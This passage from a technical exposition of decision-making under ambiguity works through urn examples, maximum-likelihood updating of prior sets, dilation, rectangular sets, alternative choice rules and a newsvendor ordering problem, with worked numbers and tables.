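Combining every posterior in M_t with every likelihood in L gives the one-step set P_t. Draws can shrink M_t but not L, which is the same at every date. MEU then takes the minimum expected utility over P_t. Because the bettor builds the whole set of priors from these one-step sets, plans made in advance remain preferred later.

It remains to say how M_t depends on the draws. A *theory* of the past consists of a prior μ and a list of likelihoods ℓ_1, …, ℓ_t, one for each draw. Its plausibility is the probability it gave to the observed draws s_1, …, s_t:

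Σ_θ μ(θ) ℓ_1(s_1 | θ) × … × ℓ_t(s_t | θ).

The bettor now tests whole theories and, as with the single urn, discards any whose plausibility is below α times the highest. The posteriors of the surviving theories form M_t. The bettor retests every theory from the beginning after each draw, so a discarded theory can come back.

Suppose 60 per cent of the draws are black. The most plausible theory, chosen with hindsight, is that the urn held three black balls besides the coin ball whenever the draw was black, and one whenever it was white. A rival theory is that every urn held three, in which case a white coin ball explains the 60 per cent well.

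| Draws | Chance of a black coin ball, best theory | Chance of a black coin ball, rival theory | Rival's plausibility relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.0011 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.00000005 |

The bettor drops the rival by the tenth draw when α = 0.1, but still keeps it after twenty draws when α = 0.001. By then, the chance of a black coin ball under the rival is only 0.11. More evidence can therefore increase the ambiguity for a while. Epstein and Schneider find the same effect in their calculations for α = 0.001, where the range of posteriors is wider after 20 draws than after five and narrows only later.

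### The long run

Their convergence theorem depends on how well each parameter value can explain the data when the bettor chooses the likelihoods with hindsight. Let φ(s) be the long-run share of outcome s, and let

H(θ) = Σ_s φ(s) × max over ℓ in L of ln ℓ(s | θ).

The theorem assumes finitely many parameter values and outcomes, a compact set of priors, and a compact set L of likelihoods, each of which gives every outcome a positive probability. It also requires four other conditions.

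- The share of each outcome converges with probability 1.
- A single value θ* maximizes H.
- At least one prior gives θ* positive weight.
- The priors that give θ* positive weight all give it at least some fixed minimum.

The posteriors that pass the test then converge uniformly to certainty about θ*. The one-step-ahead set converges to the set of predictions that L allows for θ*.

A short argument shows why. Suppose one prior gives θ* the weight κ, and let H_t be H calculated from the shares after t draws. The best theory then has a plausibility of at least κ exp(tH_t(θ*)), so a theory that survives has at least α times as much. After enough draws, H_t is lower for every other parameter value by some ε > 0, so those values can contribute at most exp(t(H_t(θ*) − ε)) to any theory's plausibility. Their posterior weight in a surviving theory is therefore at most

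exp(−εt)/(ακ),

which goes to zero. The argument doesn't need the fourth condition, because the test itself removes priors that give θ* too little weight.

For the changing urns, H(B) − H(W) = (2φ − 1) ln(4/3), where φ is the long-run share of black. The bettor becomes certain that the coin ball is black if φ is above 1/2 and white if φ is below 1/2. If φ is exactly 1/2, the theorem doesn't apply.

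Once the bettor is sure that the coin ball is black, the probability that the next draw is black is between 2/5 and 4/5. A bet on black is then worth 2/5 and a bet on white 1/5, compared with 3/5 and 2/5 in the urn with known odds. The range of probabilities is 0.4 wide both before the first draw and in the limit, so learning shifts the range but doesn't narrow it.

This floor holds whatever the next administrator does, as we want under distribution shift, but only if the coin ball really is black. The theorem doesn't promise that θ* is the true value. The long-run share of black draws can be anything from 2/5 to 4/5 if the coin ball is black, and anything from 1/5 to 3/5 if it is white. If the share lies between 2/5 and 3/5, the draws cannot reveal the coin ball's colour, as in the cases of partial identification. The bettor still becomes certain of one colour, unless the share is exactly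 1/2.

Suppose the coin ball is white and every administrator so far has used three black balls. The share of black draws converges to 3/5, so the bettor concludes that the coin ball is black and values a bet on black at 2/5. If the next administrator uses only one black ball, the true probability of drawing black is 1/5.

Epstein and Schneider know that the test produces this certainty. They point out that with α = 0 the bettor would keep taking both explanations seriously, and they count it as an advantage that a positive α eliminates the one with three black balls in every urn. I find that hard to reconcile with the story, in which the bettor is supposed to know nothing about how administrators choose. The theory that fits the draws best requires each administrator to have favoured the colour that was then drawn. With α = 0, a bet on black would be worth 1/5 here, and that lower bound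 would hold.

### When discarding theories makes the unknown urn attractive

The test can go wrong after a single draw, even when the urn never changes. *Learning under Ambiguity* (Heyen, 2014) uses two urns, each with one black ball, one white ball and a third of unknown colour. A fair coin decided the colour of the third ball in the risky urn. The bettor knows nothing about how the third ball in the ambiguous urn was chosen, and starts with every possible prior. The threshold α is 0.8.

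At first, a bet on black is worth 1/2 with the risky urn and 1/3 with the ambiguous one. Then one draw from each urn comes up black. The chance that the third ball in the risky urn is black rises to 2/3, so the bet on that urn is now worth 5/9, or about 0.556.

For the ambiguous urn, the most plausible prior is the one that put all its weight on a black third ball. The test discards every prior that gave a white third ball a weight above 0.4, including the fifty-fifty prior. After updating, the largest weight that any remaining prior gives a white third ball is 1/4. In this worst case, the bet is worth 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 7/12, or 0.583. The bettor now prefers the ambiguous urn, although both urns produced the same evidence.

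Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity Aversion under Maximum Likelihood Updating*, traces the reversal to the fact that a set of priors contained in a larger set may no longer be contained in it after the test is applied to both. For example, a second bettor might start with a smaller set, in which the weight on a white third ball lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Before the draw, this bettor values the ambiguous bet at 5/12, more than the first bettor's 1/3. After the black draw, the second bettor values it at 11/21, or 0.524, less than the first bettor's 0.583. The first bettor's larger set contained an extreme prior that fitted the draw very well, which raised the standard that the other priors had to meet.

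A lower threshold helps in this urn. With α at or below 0.75, the fifty-fifty prior survives one draw, and with α at or below 0.5 it survives any number of black draws. Heyen's 2014 theorem states that no positive α is safe in general, because for each one the reversal occurs in some larger urn. The proof shows that the test eventually discards the prior that treats all mixes as equally probable. That is enough to produce the reversal with one unknown ball, but not with more.

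In Heyen's example, an urn holds two black balls, two white balls and two unknown ones. After four black draws with α = 0.5, the test has discarded the uniform prior but kept one that puts weight 0.27 on four black balls and 0.73 on three. Under that prior, the next ball is black with probability 0.59, compared with 0.61 for the risky version of the urn, so the bettor still prefers known odds. Low thresholds may therefore be safer than the theorem suggests.

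Heyen proposes two fixes. In the first, the bettor treats some priors as essential and compares every theory with the least plausible essential prior instead of the most plausible prior overall. If the fifty-fifty prior is essential and α is 0.8, a bet on black from the three-ball urn is worth 4/9 after the black draw, below the 5/9 for known odds. In the second, the bettor sets α to 0, so that nothing is discarded, and leaves the most extreme priors out of the initial set. If the weight on a white third ball starts between 0.05 and 0.95, the bet is worth 0.37 after the black draw, and the bettor still learns the mix in the long run.

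Heyen prefers the second repair because it is simpler, but Heyen's analysis assumes a single likelihood. With changing urns, the repair has a drawback. If 60 per cent of the draws are black, a bettor with α = 0 never reaches a conclusion about the coin ball, and a bet on either colour is worth only 1/5. A designer who wants a floor that holds should find this drawback acceptable.

### What the bettor decides in advance

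The model does not specify how to divide the urn's features between θ and L. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that they take this division as given, and add that a Bayesian does so too, in an extreme form, by treating everything about the mechanism as learnable. In the urn example, the instructions to the administrators determine the division, but in most applications someone has to judge which features will last. If the coin ball could also change between draws, the floor of 2/5 would be wrong however many draws supported it.

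The size of L is also a judgment. Epstein and Schneider allow a bettor to consider only averages of λ between 2 − ε and 2 + ε. With ε = 0.5, a bettor who is sure of a black coin ball values a bet on black at (1.5 + 1)/5 = 0.5. This bettor is bolder than one with ε = 1, but the true probability is only 0.4 if the administrator uses a single black ball. A bettor can learn from past draws that the range was too narrow on average, but can't use them to test what the next administrator will do.

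Epstein and Schneider's application to the stock market separates the two kinds of uncertainty neatly. Their investor treats the average monthly return as θ + λ_t, where θ is constant and λ_t can change every month but stays between −λ̄ and λ̄. When trading is frequent, the range of average returns that the investor considers after t months is

r ± (λ̄ + σ√(−2 ln α)/√t),

where r is the average return so far and σ the standard deviation of monthly returns. The second term is sampling error, and it shrinks with more data. The term λ̄ stays forever. With α = 0.15 and American data from 1926 to 2004, the sampling error is still about 4.2 percentage points a year on either side. If λ̄ is 0.1 points a month, it adds another 1.2.

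An investor who looks one period ahead buys stocks only if their expected return exceeds the safe asset's at every point in the range. With α = 0.15 and λ̄ = 0, the share of wealth in stocks rises from 5.8 per cent at the end of 1976 to 59.3 per cent at the end of 2004, partly because the range narrows. A Bayesian with logarithmic utility and a diffuse prior would decide how much to invest from the estimate r alone, whether it came from five years of data or fifty.

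### Symmetric evidence about urns that may differ

A Bayesian could object that ordinary theory already covers urns about which we know equally little, because we can use an *exchangeable* prior for them. A prior over sequences of draws is exchangeable if reordering a sequence never changes its probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that, for an endless sequence, such a prior is always an average of models in which the draws are independent and have the same distribution. Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, argue that combining exchangeability with expected utility commits the bettor to complete confidence that the urns are identical, even though knowing equally little about every urn doesn't justify that confidence.

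*De Finetti meets Ellsberg* (Epstein and Seo, 2014) describes choices that would reveal a person's doubts. We can apply one of them to the changing urns. Suppose the bettor is sure that the coin ball is black, and a coin toss will decide between a bet on black and a bet on white. If both bets concern the next urn, the combination is worth 1/2, as in Ellsberg's problem. If the bet on white instead concerns the urn after that, the combination is still worth 1/2 when the urns are identical. If the urns may differ, the worst case is one black ball besides the coin ball in the next urn and three in the one after, so the combination is worth 1/2 × 2/5 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.3. A Bayesian with an exchangeable prior must be indifferent between the two combinations.

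Epstein and Seo's model captures this preference by replacing de Finetti's unknown probability with an unknown set of probabilities. If the coin ball is black, the set is the interval from 2/5 to 4/5, and if it is white, the interval from 1/5 to 3/5. The bettor can learn which interval applies. Each urn may have its own probability within that interval, and the bettor assumes nothing about how these probabilities vary from urn to urn.

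Learning in such a model requires a sacrifice. In *Symmetry or Dynamic Consistency?* (Epstein and Seo, 2011), they study the conflict between symmetry, consistent planning and ambiguity. The 2014 article spells out the result for three properties:

- The order of the urns doesn't matter to the bettor.
- Outcomes that can no longer occur don't matter either.
- The bettor never wants to abandon a plan made in advance.

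Under weak further conditions, a person with all three properties has a utility function that is additive across states. For an MEU bettor, this means having a single prior. Epstein and Schneider's bettor keeps the second and third properties but gives up the first. Giving it up makes sense when the draws happen one after another, but is harder to justify when all the urns are opened together, as with data from many markets or countries.

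Epstein and Seo therefore weaken the third, requiring consistency only when the bettor takes one sample and then bets once and for all on the remaining urns. The bettor has a single prior over the intervals and updates it by Bayes' rule. An interval doesn't give the sample a unique probability, so the bettor averages over the probabilities in the interval, with weights that may differ from person to person.

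With equal weights, this method avoids the false certainty about the coin ball. If 55 per cent of a very large sample is black, both intervals contain 0.55 and have the same width, so they fit the sample equally well. The chance that the coin ball is black stays at 1/2, and a bet on black is worth 1/2 × 2/5 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.3. Epstein and Schneider's test would give 0.4 with any positive α, and 0.2 with α = 0. If 70 per cent of the sample is black, only one interval contains the share, and the bettor becomes sure that the coin ball is black. The value of 0.3 is an average over the coin ball's two colours, not a guaranteed minimum, because the chance of drawing black can be as low as 1/5 if the coin ball is white.

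### Following the shifts with a single prior

All these bettors prepare for a change that could come at any draw. A Bayesian with one prior can instead try to notice a change quickly and adapt. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study an investor who divides wealth among assets that each pay off in one state and who wants log wealth to grow as fast as possible. They measure *regret* as the shortfall in log wealth relative to a benchmark investor who knows when each shift will come and which distribution will follow.

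Ordinary Bayesian updating can fail badly after one shift, even if both distributions are on the investor's list of candidates. Suppose there are two states, and the first has a probability of 3/4 for 2,000 periods and 1/4 for the next 1,000. Before the shift, the log odds in favour of the first distribution grow by an average of 0.55 per period. After it, they fall at the same rate, so the investor would need another 2,000 periods to return to even odds. The investor therefore bets on the wrong distribution for the remaining 1,000 periods and loses an average of about 0.55 in log wealth per period, compared with betting on the right one. If the shift always comes after two thirds of the periods, regret grows in proportion to the total number of periods.

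Their remedy is to stop any model's weight from becoming too small. After period t, the investor applies Bayes' rule to get a provisional weight w_k for each of K models, then adds 1/t² and rescales:

new weight of model k = (w_k + 1/t²)/(1 + K/t²).

After 2,000 periods, the neglected model still has a weight of about one in four million. The log odds against it are about 15, so at 0.55 per period the investor needs only about 28 periods to return to even odds. The additions also shrink fast enough that they cause little regret if nothing changes. Easley and colleagues prove that if there is no shift, regret stays below a constant with high probability. If the distribution stays the same within each of n phases, regret over T periods is at most of order n log T.

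The result covers only shifts between distributions on the list. If the new distribution isn't on it, regret can again grow in proportion to T. The paper proposes a separate method for faulty lists, which runs a *no-regret* algorithm alongside the Bayesian one. The no-regret algorithm needs no list of models, and its average regret relative to the best fixed investment in hindsight goes to zero. The investor switches to it permanently if the Bayesian algorithm falls too far behind.

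To compare this approach with MEU, suppose the coin ball is known to be black. The administrators use three black balls for 2,000 draws and one black ball after that. Before each draw, the bettor chooses between a bet on black and a sure utility of 0.5. The MEU bettor values the bet at 0.4, so he always takes the sure utility and gives up 0.3 per draw during the first phase, or 600 in total. A bettor who uses the regularized update with the models 4/5 and 2/5 collects nearly all of that 600. After the shift, this bettor keeps betting on black for about 43 draws on average and loses 0.1 each time, or about 4 in total.

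So if phases are long and every draw matters equally, the MEU bettor gives up far too much for protection. But at the first draw after the shift, the other bettor still values the bet at nearly 0.8 when it is worth 0.4. That bettor needs 43 draws to adapt, which is too late if most of the stakes are on the first one. The regret bound also becomes useless if the mix changes at nearly every draw, because n log T then grows faster than T. The floor of 2/5 holds however often the administrators change the mix, as long as they follow their instructions.

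## A signal that makes a fair coin's odds uncertain

New draws from the changing urns sometimes widened the bettor's range of probabilities for a while. A single signal can even make a known probability completely unknown, whichever way the signal comes out.

Suppose someone tosses two coins out of the bettor's sight. Coin X is fair. Coin Y lands heads with an unknown probability q, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and the tosses are independent. The bettor's set contains one prior for each q. The bettor then learns only whether the coins match.

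A match has probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ under every prior. Bayes' rule therefore gives

P(X heads | match) = ½q/½ = q and P(X heads | no match) = ½(1 − q)/½ = 1 − q.

After either signal, the probability that X landed heads ranges from 0 to 1. To an MEU bettor, a bet that pays 1 if X landed heads is worth 0.5 before the signal and 0 after it. If the alternative is a sure 0.4, the bettor prefers the bet at first but takes the 0.4 after either signal. A bettor who foresees this would pay up to 0.1 to avoid the signal. Discarding priors that fit the evidence badly doesn't narrow the range, because every prior gave the signal the same probability.

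This widening of the range after every possible signal is called *dilation*. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that it conflicts with the Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a final decision.

Dilation looks less strange when the roles are reversed. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) presents a pair of coins where seeing how one landed widens the probability of a match from 1/2 to a range from 0 to 1. If the bettor sees the fair coin land heads, a match means that coin Y also landed heads, and the bettor never knew the odds of that.

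### When dilation occurs

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman gave a general account in 1993. Let A be the event of interest. A signal dilates A if, for each value B that the signal can take,

lowest P(A | B) ≤ lowest P(A) ≤ highest P(A) ≤ highest P(A | B),

where the lowest and highest values are over the set of priors. The dilation is strict if the two outer inequalities are strict.

Their account is based on whether the signal and the event are dependent. Strict dilation requires the signal B to be evidence for the event A under some prior in the set and against it under another. One prior must have a P(A | B) below the lowest P(A), and so below its own P(A), and another must have a P(A | B) above the highest P(A), and so above its own. If the set is convex, a gradual move from one of these priors to the other passes through a prior that makes A and B independent.

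If all the priors agree on P(A) and the signal has two possible values, this is also sufficient, so B only has to support A under one prior and count against it under another. In the coin example, a match supports heads if q is above 1/2 and counts against it if q is below 1/2.

| Range of q | P(X heads) after a match | P(X heads) after no match | Dilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
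| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | No |

In the last row the signal still creates ambiguity about X, but it is useful because the bettor knows which way it points.

Obradović and Ziegler (2026) show in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* that medical tests can have the same effect. A test's *sensitivity* is the probability that an ill person tests positive, and its *specificity* is the probability that a healthy person tests negative. If the two add up to 1, a positive result is equally probable for ill and healthy people, so the test is uninformative. When doctors are unsure of these rates, the advice in the medical literature is to apply Bayes' rule to every admissible pair. Obradović and Ziegler prove that a test then causes dilation exactly when the admissible pairs include one that adds up to 1 and one that does not. Their definition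 is slightly broader than strict dilation, since it allows the original probability to lie at an end of the new range. In the coin example, a match is a positive result on a test for heads whose sensitivity and specificity are both q, so they add up to 1 when q = 1/2.

Doctors are often unsure of the rates because researchers usually evaluate a new test against another imperfect test. A study from early 2020 recommended chest CT scans for detecting COVID-19 because 96.5 per cent of patients who had tested positive on a laboratory test also had positive scans. Some Dutch hospitals adopted the scans, partly because of this study. Obradović and Ziegler reanalysed the study's data and found them consistent with dilation, though this does not show that dilation occurred. An MEU doctor who knows that a test induces dilation gains nothing from ordering it, and should refuse it if it has any cost.

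### Choosing a plan or choosing after the signal

The bettor can also decide before seeing the signal what to do in each case. There are four such plans, since the bettor can choose either the bet on heads or the sure 0.4 in each case.

| Plan | Expected utility | V |
|---|---|---|
| Bet after either signal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bet only after a match | 0.2 + 0.5q | 0.2 |
| Bet only after no match | 0.7 − 0.5q | 0.2 |
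| Take 0.4 after either signal | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best plan is to bet after either signal. But a bettor who waits for the signal and then applies MEU ends up following the last plan, which is worse than the first by 0.1 whatever q is. The two approaches differ because the worst prior after a match has q = 0, while the worst prior after no match has q = 1. No single prior is the worst in both cases, so the minimum for the whole plan is higher than the average of the two separate minimums:

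min over q of [½q + ½(1 − q)] = ½, but ½ × min q + ½ × min (1 − q) = 0.

For a Bayesian, choosing a plan before the signal and choosing an act after it lead to the same decisions. Under one prior, a plan's expected utility is the sum, over signals, of each signal's probability times the expected utility of the act the plan prescribes after that signal. Choosing the best act after each signal maximizes every term and therefore the sum.

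*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explains the difference with two games against a bookie who chooses the prior. If the bookie must choose before the signal, the agent's best defence is the best advance plan. If the bookie can choose after seeing the signal, it is to apply MEU after the signal. The paper concludes that neither approach is inconsistent as long as the agent knows which game is being played.

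The first game fits the coins, because q is fixed before anyone tosses them. Suppose q = 0.1 and the bettor plays many times. The bet on heads wins after 10 per cent of the matches and 90 per cent of the mismatches, so it wins half the time. A bettor who always takes the sure payment gets 0.4. The bettor could never learn q from the matches alone, because half of the tosses match whatever q is. A bettor who also saw how X landed could learn q and do even better.

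### When ignoring the signal is best

The best plan in the coin problem is to ignore the signal. In *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), Grünwald and Halpern discuss a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. The disease may depend on the neighbourhood, but the doctor has no idea how. Suppose 90 per cent of such patients have flu. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is right 90 per cent of the time. If the doctor instead updates every prior on the address, the probability of flu could be anything from 0 to 1. Under MEU, the doctor then chooses the diagnosis by tossing a fair coin and is right only half the time.

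Using the signal can't raise V when all the priors agree on the probabilities of whatever determines the payoff and one of them makes the signal independent of it. Under that prior, no plan has a higher expected utility than the best act chosen without the signal, so no plan's V can exceed that act's expected utility. Ignoring the signal and choosing that act achieves this value under every prior. The argument applies to any case of strict dilation where the set of priors is convex, the event's probability is known and the signal has two possible values, because the set then contains a prior that makes the event and the signal independent.

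If q were between 0.7 and 0.9, ignoring the signal would be a mistake, because betting only after a match would have a V of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, compared with 0.5 for always betting. A bettor who waited for the signal would make the same choices, so the conflict would disappear.

Grünwald and Halpern also require that the payoffs not depend on the signal. Suppose a seller who knows that q = 0.1 offers the bet for 0.4, but only after a match. A bettor who ignores the signal buys it and loses 0.3 on average. The value of 0.5 is an average over both signals, so it does not protect the bettor from a seller who chooses when to offer the bet.

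In other problems, the best plan uses the signal but differs from what MEU would choose after seeing it. Grünwald and Halpern use the Monty Hall problem, where a car is equally likely to be behind each of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat. The contestant may then switch to the other closed door. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either door 2 or door 3, and the contestant doesn't know how the host chooses. Suppose a contestant who switches and misses the car loses an extra 0.1.

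| Approach | Probability of switching | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Best advance plan | 100% | 67% |
| MEU after the host opens a door | 48% | 49% |
| Ignoring which door the host opened | 0% | 33% |

After the host opens a door, the probability that the car is behind door 1 could be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on how the host chooses. A contestant who then applies MEU switches a little less than half the time. But the host cannot favour both doors, and always switching wins with probability 2/3 however the host chooses.

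### Enlarging the set

Another solution is to change the set of priors so that the bettor never wants to abandon a plan. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) do this with *rectangular* sets. At each stage, the bettor considers a set of probabilities for the next piece of information, and a rectangular set contains every prior formed by combining these probabilities across stages.

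In the coin problem, the first piece of information is whether the coins match, which has probability 1/2. Let a be the probability of heads after a match and b the probability of heads after no match. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The original set contains only pairs with b = 1 − a, because both depend on the same q. The rectangular set contains every pair, so before the signal the probability of heads is

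½a + ½b,

which can be anything from 0 to 1.

The bet on heads is now worth 0 from the start. The bettor takes the 0.4 both before and after the signal, so they have no reason to avoid learning whether the coins match. But to get this consistency, the bettor has to give up the one thing they knew for certain, that X is fair. With a = b = 0, for example, coin X always lands tails.

Epstein and Schneider assume that a person satisfies the MEU axioms at every stage and cares only about outcomes that can still occur. They prove that, under some further conditions, such a person sticks to every plan if and only if the set of priors is rectangular and the person updates it prior by prior.

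An urn of 90 balls illustrates the drawback. Thirty are red and the rest are blue or green, with between 15 and 45 blue balls. A person learns whether one ball is green before betting on its colour.

| Bet | V, original set | V, rectangular set | V after learning that the ball isn't green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 |

With the original set, the person prefers "blue or green" at first but switches to "red or green" after learning that the ball isn't green. The rectangular set prevents the switch by making the person prefer "red or green" from the start. But "blue or green" has a known probability of 2/3, and preferring it is the usual Ellsberg choice. Epstein and Schneider accept that requiring consistent plans is problematic in a case like this.

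The construction also depends on what the person will learn first. If the first news were whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular. So two people who know the same facts about the urn may need different sets if they expect to learn different things first.

Rectangular sets are more natural when something really can change at each stage. With the changing urns, a new administrator can choose again after every draw, so it makes sense to combine the possibilities freely. Epstein and Schneider give a similar example of a process that moves up or down by one at each step, where the probability of moving up can vary from step to step within a fixed interval.

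The coin problem has no such second choice, because q stays the same whether or not the coins match. Like the regulator in Lim's example, a bettor who waits for the signal and then applies MEU is in effect using the larger set from the start, and that set includes the belief that coin X may be biased.

### Sticking to the plan or changing the update

A bettor can also keep the original set of priors, choose the best plan in advance and follow it after the signal. This achieves the 0.5, but after a match the bettor has to turn down a sure 0.4 for a bet whose probability of winning may be 0, because the same plan would have done well if the coins had not matched. The objection from the sunk-cost example applies here too, since an outcome that can no longer occur affects the choice. The bettor also has to foresee every possible signal and compare whole plans, because the worst prior depends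 on what the plan does after each signal.

Some economists have changed the updating rule instead. According to Obradović and Ziegler, the *proxy* rule of Gul and Pesendorfer and the *contraction* rule of Tang both prevent dilation. They also cite an experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva in which people who received a signal that causes dilation did not behave as the standard models predict. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) treats dilation as a reason to look for updating methods that can narrow the range of probabilities.

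Grünwald and Halpern judge updating rules by *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10 per cent of the days with a 10 per cent forecast, and similarly for every other forecast. In the coin problem, prior-by-prior updating gives the forecast "anything from 0 to 1" after either signal. The bettor therefore makes the same forecast every time, and X lands heads half the time under every prior. Always forecasting 1/2 would be calibrated, so the bettor's forecast is vaguer than it needs to be.

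But a calibrated forecast can still be badly wrong after one of the signals. If q = 0.1, X lands heads after only 10 per cent of the matches. An updating rule that keeps the forecast at 1/2 therefore protects the bettor on average over both signals, but not after each one. Prior-by-prior updating does protect the bettor after each signal, though in this example it guarantees only the sure 0.4.

### Allowing more than one choice

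The bettor could also keep prior-by-prior updating and replace the maxmin rule. The philosopher Isaac Levi's *E-admissibility* permits an act if it has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set. *Maximality*, a rule associated with Peter Walley, permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected utility under every prior.

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare these rules with MEU in a two-state problem where the first state's probability is between 0.25 and 0.75.

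| Act | Expected utility | MEU | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 on the first state | 0.25 to 0.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bet 1 on the second state | 0.25 to 0.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Take a sure 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes | No | Yes |

E-admissibility rules out the sure 0.4 because at least one of the bets is worth 0.5 or more under each prior. Maximality permits it because neither bet is better than the sure 0.4 under every prior. If the person can toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, the toss is worth 0.5 under every prior. Maximality then rules out the sure 0.4 as well, and MEU selects the toss.

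In the two-coin problem, betting on heads after a match is better than taking the sure payment if q is above 0.4, and worse if q is below 0.4. Both rules therefore permit either choice, so a bettor who planned to bet can still do so without breaking either rule.

The drawback is that the rules don't require the bettor to follow it. Taking 0.4 after both signals is not an E-admissible plan, because it would be best only if q were both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. But once the bettor knows the signal, E-admissibility permits taking the 0.4, whichever signal it was. The bettor can therefore choose permissibly after each signal and still carry out a plan that does worse under every prior than always betting. The rules also provide no floor on expected utility, since they permit betting after a match, when the bet's expected utility may be 0.

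### Building a new set as data arrive

All these remedies apply to a bettor who updates one initial set of priors. Designers often build a new set around the latest estimate instead, as the farmer did after 1,000 seasons. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) shows how this can also reverse a plan, even when no signal causes dilation.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, L and H. The initial set gives H a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, with a central estimate of 0.5. A signal that has probability 0.8 under H and 0.2 under L raises the central estimate to 0.8. Updating every prior in the set gives a range from 0.632 to 0.903, but the designer instead builds a new range from 0.7 to 0.9. The designer can choose a risky act that pays 1 under H and −1 under L, or a safe act that pays 0.3 under both.

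| Set after the signal | Lowest value of the risky act | MEU choice |
|---|---|---|
| Updated, 0.632 to 0.903 | 0.263 | Safe |
| Newly built, 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.400 | Risky |

The designer planned to choose the safe act after this signal, but the risky act is the better choice under the new set. Measured under the updated set, switching to the risky act causes a loss of 0.037. Yanç calls the loss from later rebuilding, measured under the original set, the *price of relearning*.

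Bayes' rule adds the same number to the log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], under every prior, here ln 4, or about 1.39. The range of log odds therefore shifts from between −0.85 and 0.85 to between 0.54 and 2.23, and its width stays at 1.69. The newly built range is only 1.35 wide, so it conflicts with the updated one. To match the updated set after every possible signal, a new set must keep the same width. If the width must also shrink to zero in the long run, it must start at zero, which leaves a single prior.

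Yanç proves a general version of this argument. A rule for building sets cannot have all three of the following properties:

- It leaves some ambiguity, so the set does not always consist of a single prior.
- It is exactly consistent over time, so each new set equals the prior-by-prior update of the previous one.
- The whole set, and not just its centre, shrinks to the true distribution over the hypotheses.

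The theorem assumes that there are finitely many hypotheses and that every prior gives each of them a positive probability. It also assumes that the rule builds a compact set from the date and the current central estimate, and that the set changes continuously with that estimate. Some possible signals must be arbitrarily weak evidence, and together the signals must be able to move the relative odds of the hypotheses in every direction. Finally, the distribution to which the set shrinks must give every hypothesis a positive probability.

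These assumptions can fail in ordinary problems. The signal in the example always multiplies or divides the odds by four, so it is never weak evidence. Under partial identification, the data cannot change the odds between some hypotheses.

The last assumption explains why the theorem does not contradict the earlier results on learning from one urn. In the three-ball urn, the odds in favour of a frequency of 2/3 were always three times as high under one prior as under the other, so the gap in log odds never changed. The two predictions still converged, because the probability of the same frequency approached one under both priors. The other frequency's probability therefore approached zero, and the assumption rules out that limit. The theorem applies when the set shrinks to a point while more than one hypothesis remains possible.

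Rectangular sets keep plans consistent as long as the designer continues to update the same set, but they do not solve this problem because here the designer replaces the set. A designer who mainly wants a guaranteed minimum can give up exact consistency, because the guarantee holds for any new set that contains the true distribution, whether or not it matches the old one. But the designer then can't count on carrying out plans made with the earlier set.

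## Ordering stock when demand may shift

A seller buys stock for 1 per unit and sells it for 3. Demand will be either 10 or 20 units, the seller must order before finding out which, and leftover stock is worthless. The seller is willing to say only that the probability p of high demand is between 0.3 and 0.7. Operations researchers call this a *newsvendor problem*.

An order of x units, with x between 10 and 20, earns 30 − x if demand is low and 2x if it is high. Its expected profit is

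30(1 − p) + x(3p − 1),

so extra stock raises expected profit when p is above 1/3 and lowers it when p is below 1/3. For any order above 10, the lowest expected profit is at p = 0.3 and equals 21 − 0.1x. MEU therefore orders 10 units, which always sell out and earn exactly 20. If p is really 0.7, an order of 20 has an expected profit of 31, so the MEU seller gives up 11.

### Minimizing regret instead

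*Minimax regret* chooses the act whose largest shortfall from a benchmark is as small as possible. Let the benchmark be the best order for the true p, which is 10 if p is below 1/3 and 20 if it is above. An order of x falls short by (1 − 3p)(x − 10) when p is below 1/3 and by (3p − 1)(20 − x) when it is above. Over the seller's range, the largest shortfalls are 0.1(x − 10), at p = 0.3, and 1.1(20 − x), at p = 0.7. If the seller can order fractions of a unit, minimax regret chooses the order that makes these equal, which is about 19.2 units, with a shortfall of about 0.9 in each case.

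A different benchmark leads to a different order. The seller could compare each order's profit with that of someone who knows the actual demand in advance, or choose the order that guarantees the largest share of the best expected profit.

| Rule | Order | Lowest expected profit | Expected profit at p = 0.7 | Largest regret against the best order for the true p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEU | 10 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
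| Minimax regret against the best order for the true p | 19.2 | 19.1 | 30.1 | 0.9 |
| Minimax regret against someone who knows the demand | 16.7 | 19.3 | 27.3 | 3.7 |
| Highest guaranteed share of the best expected profit | 18.8 | 19.1 | 29.6 | 1.4 |

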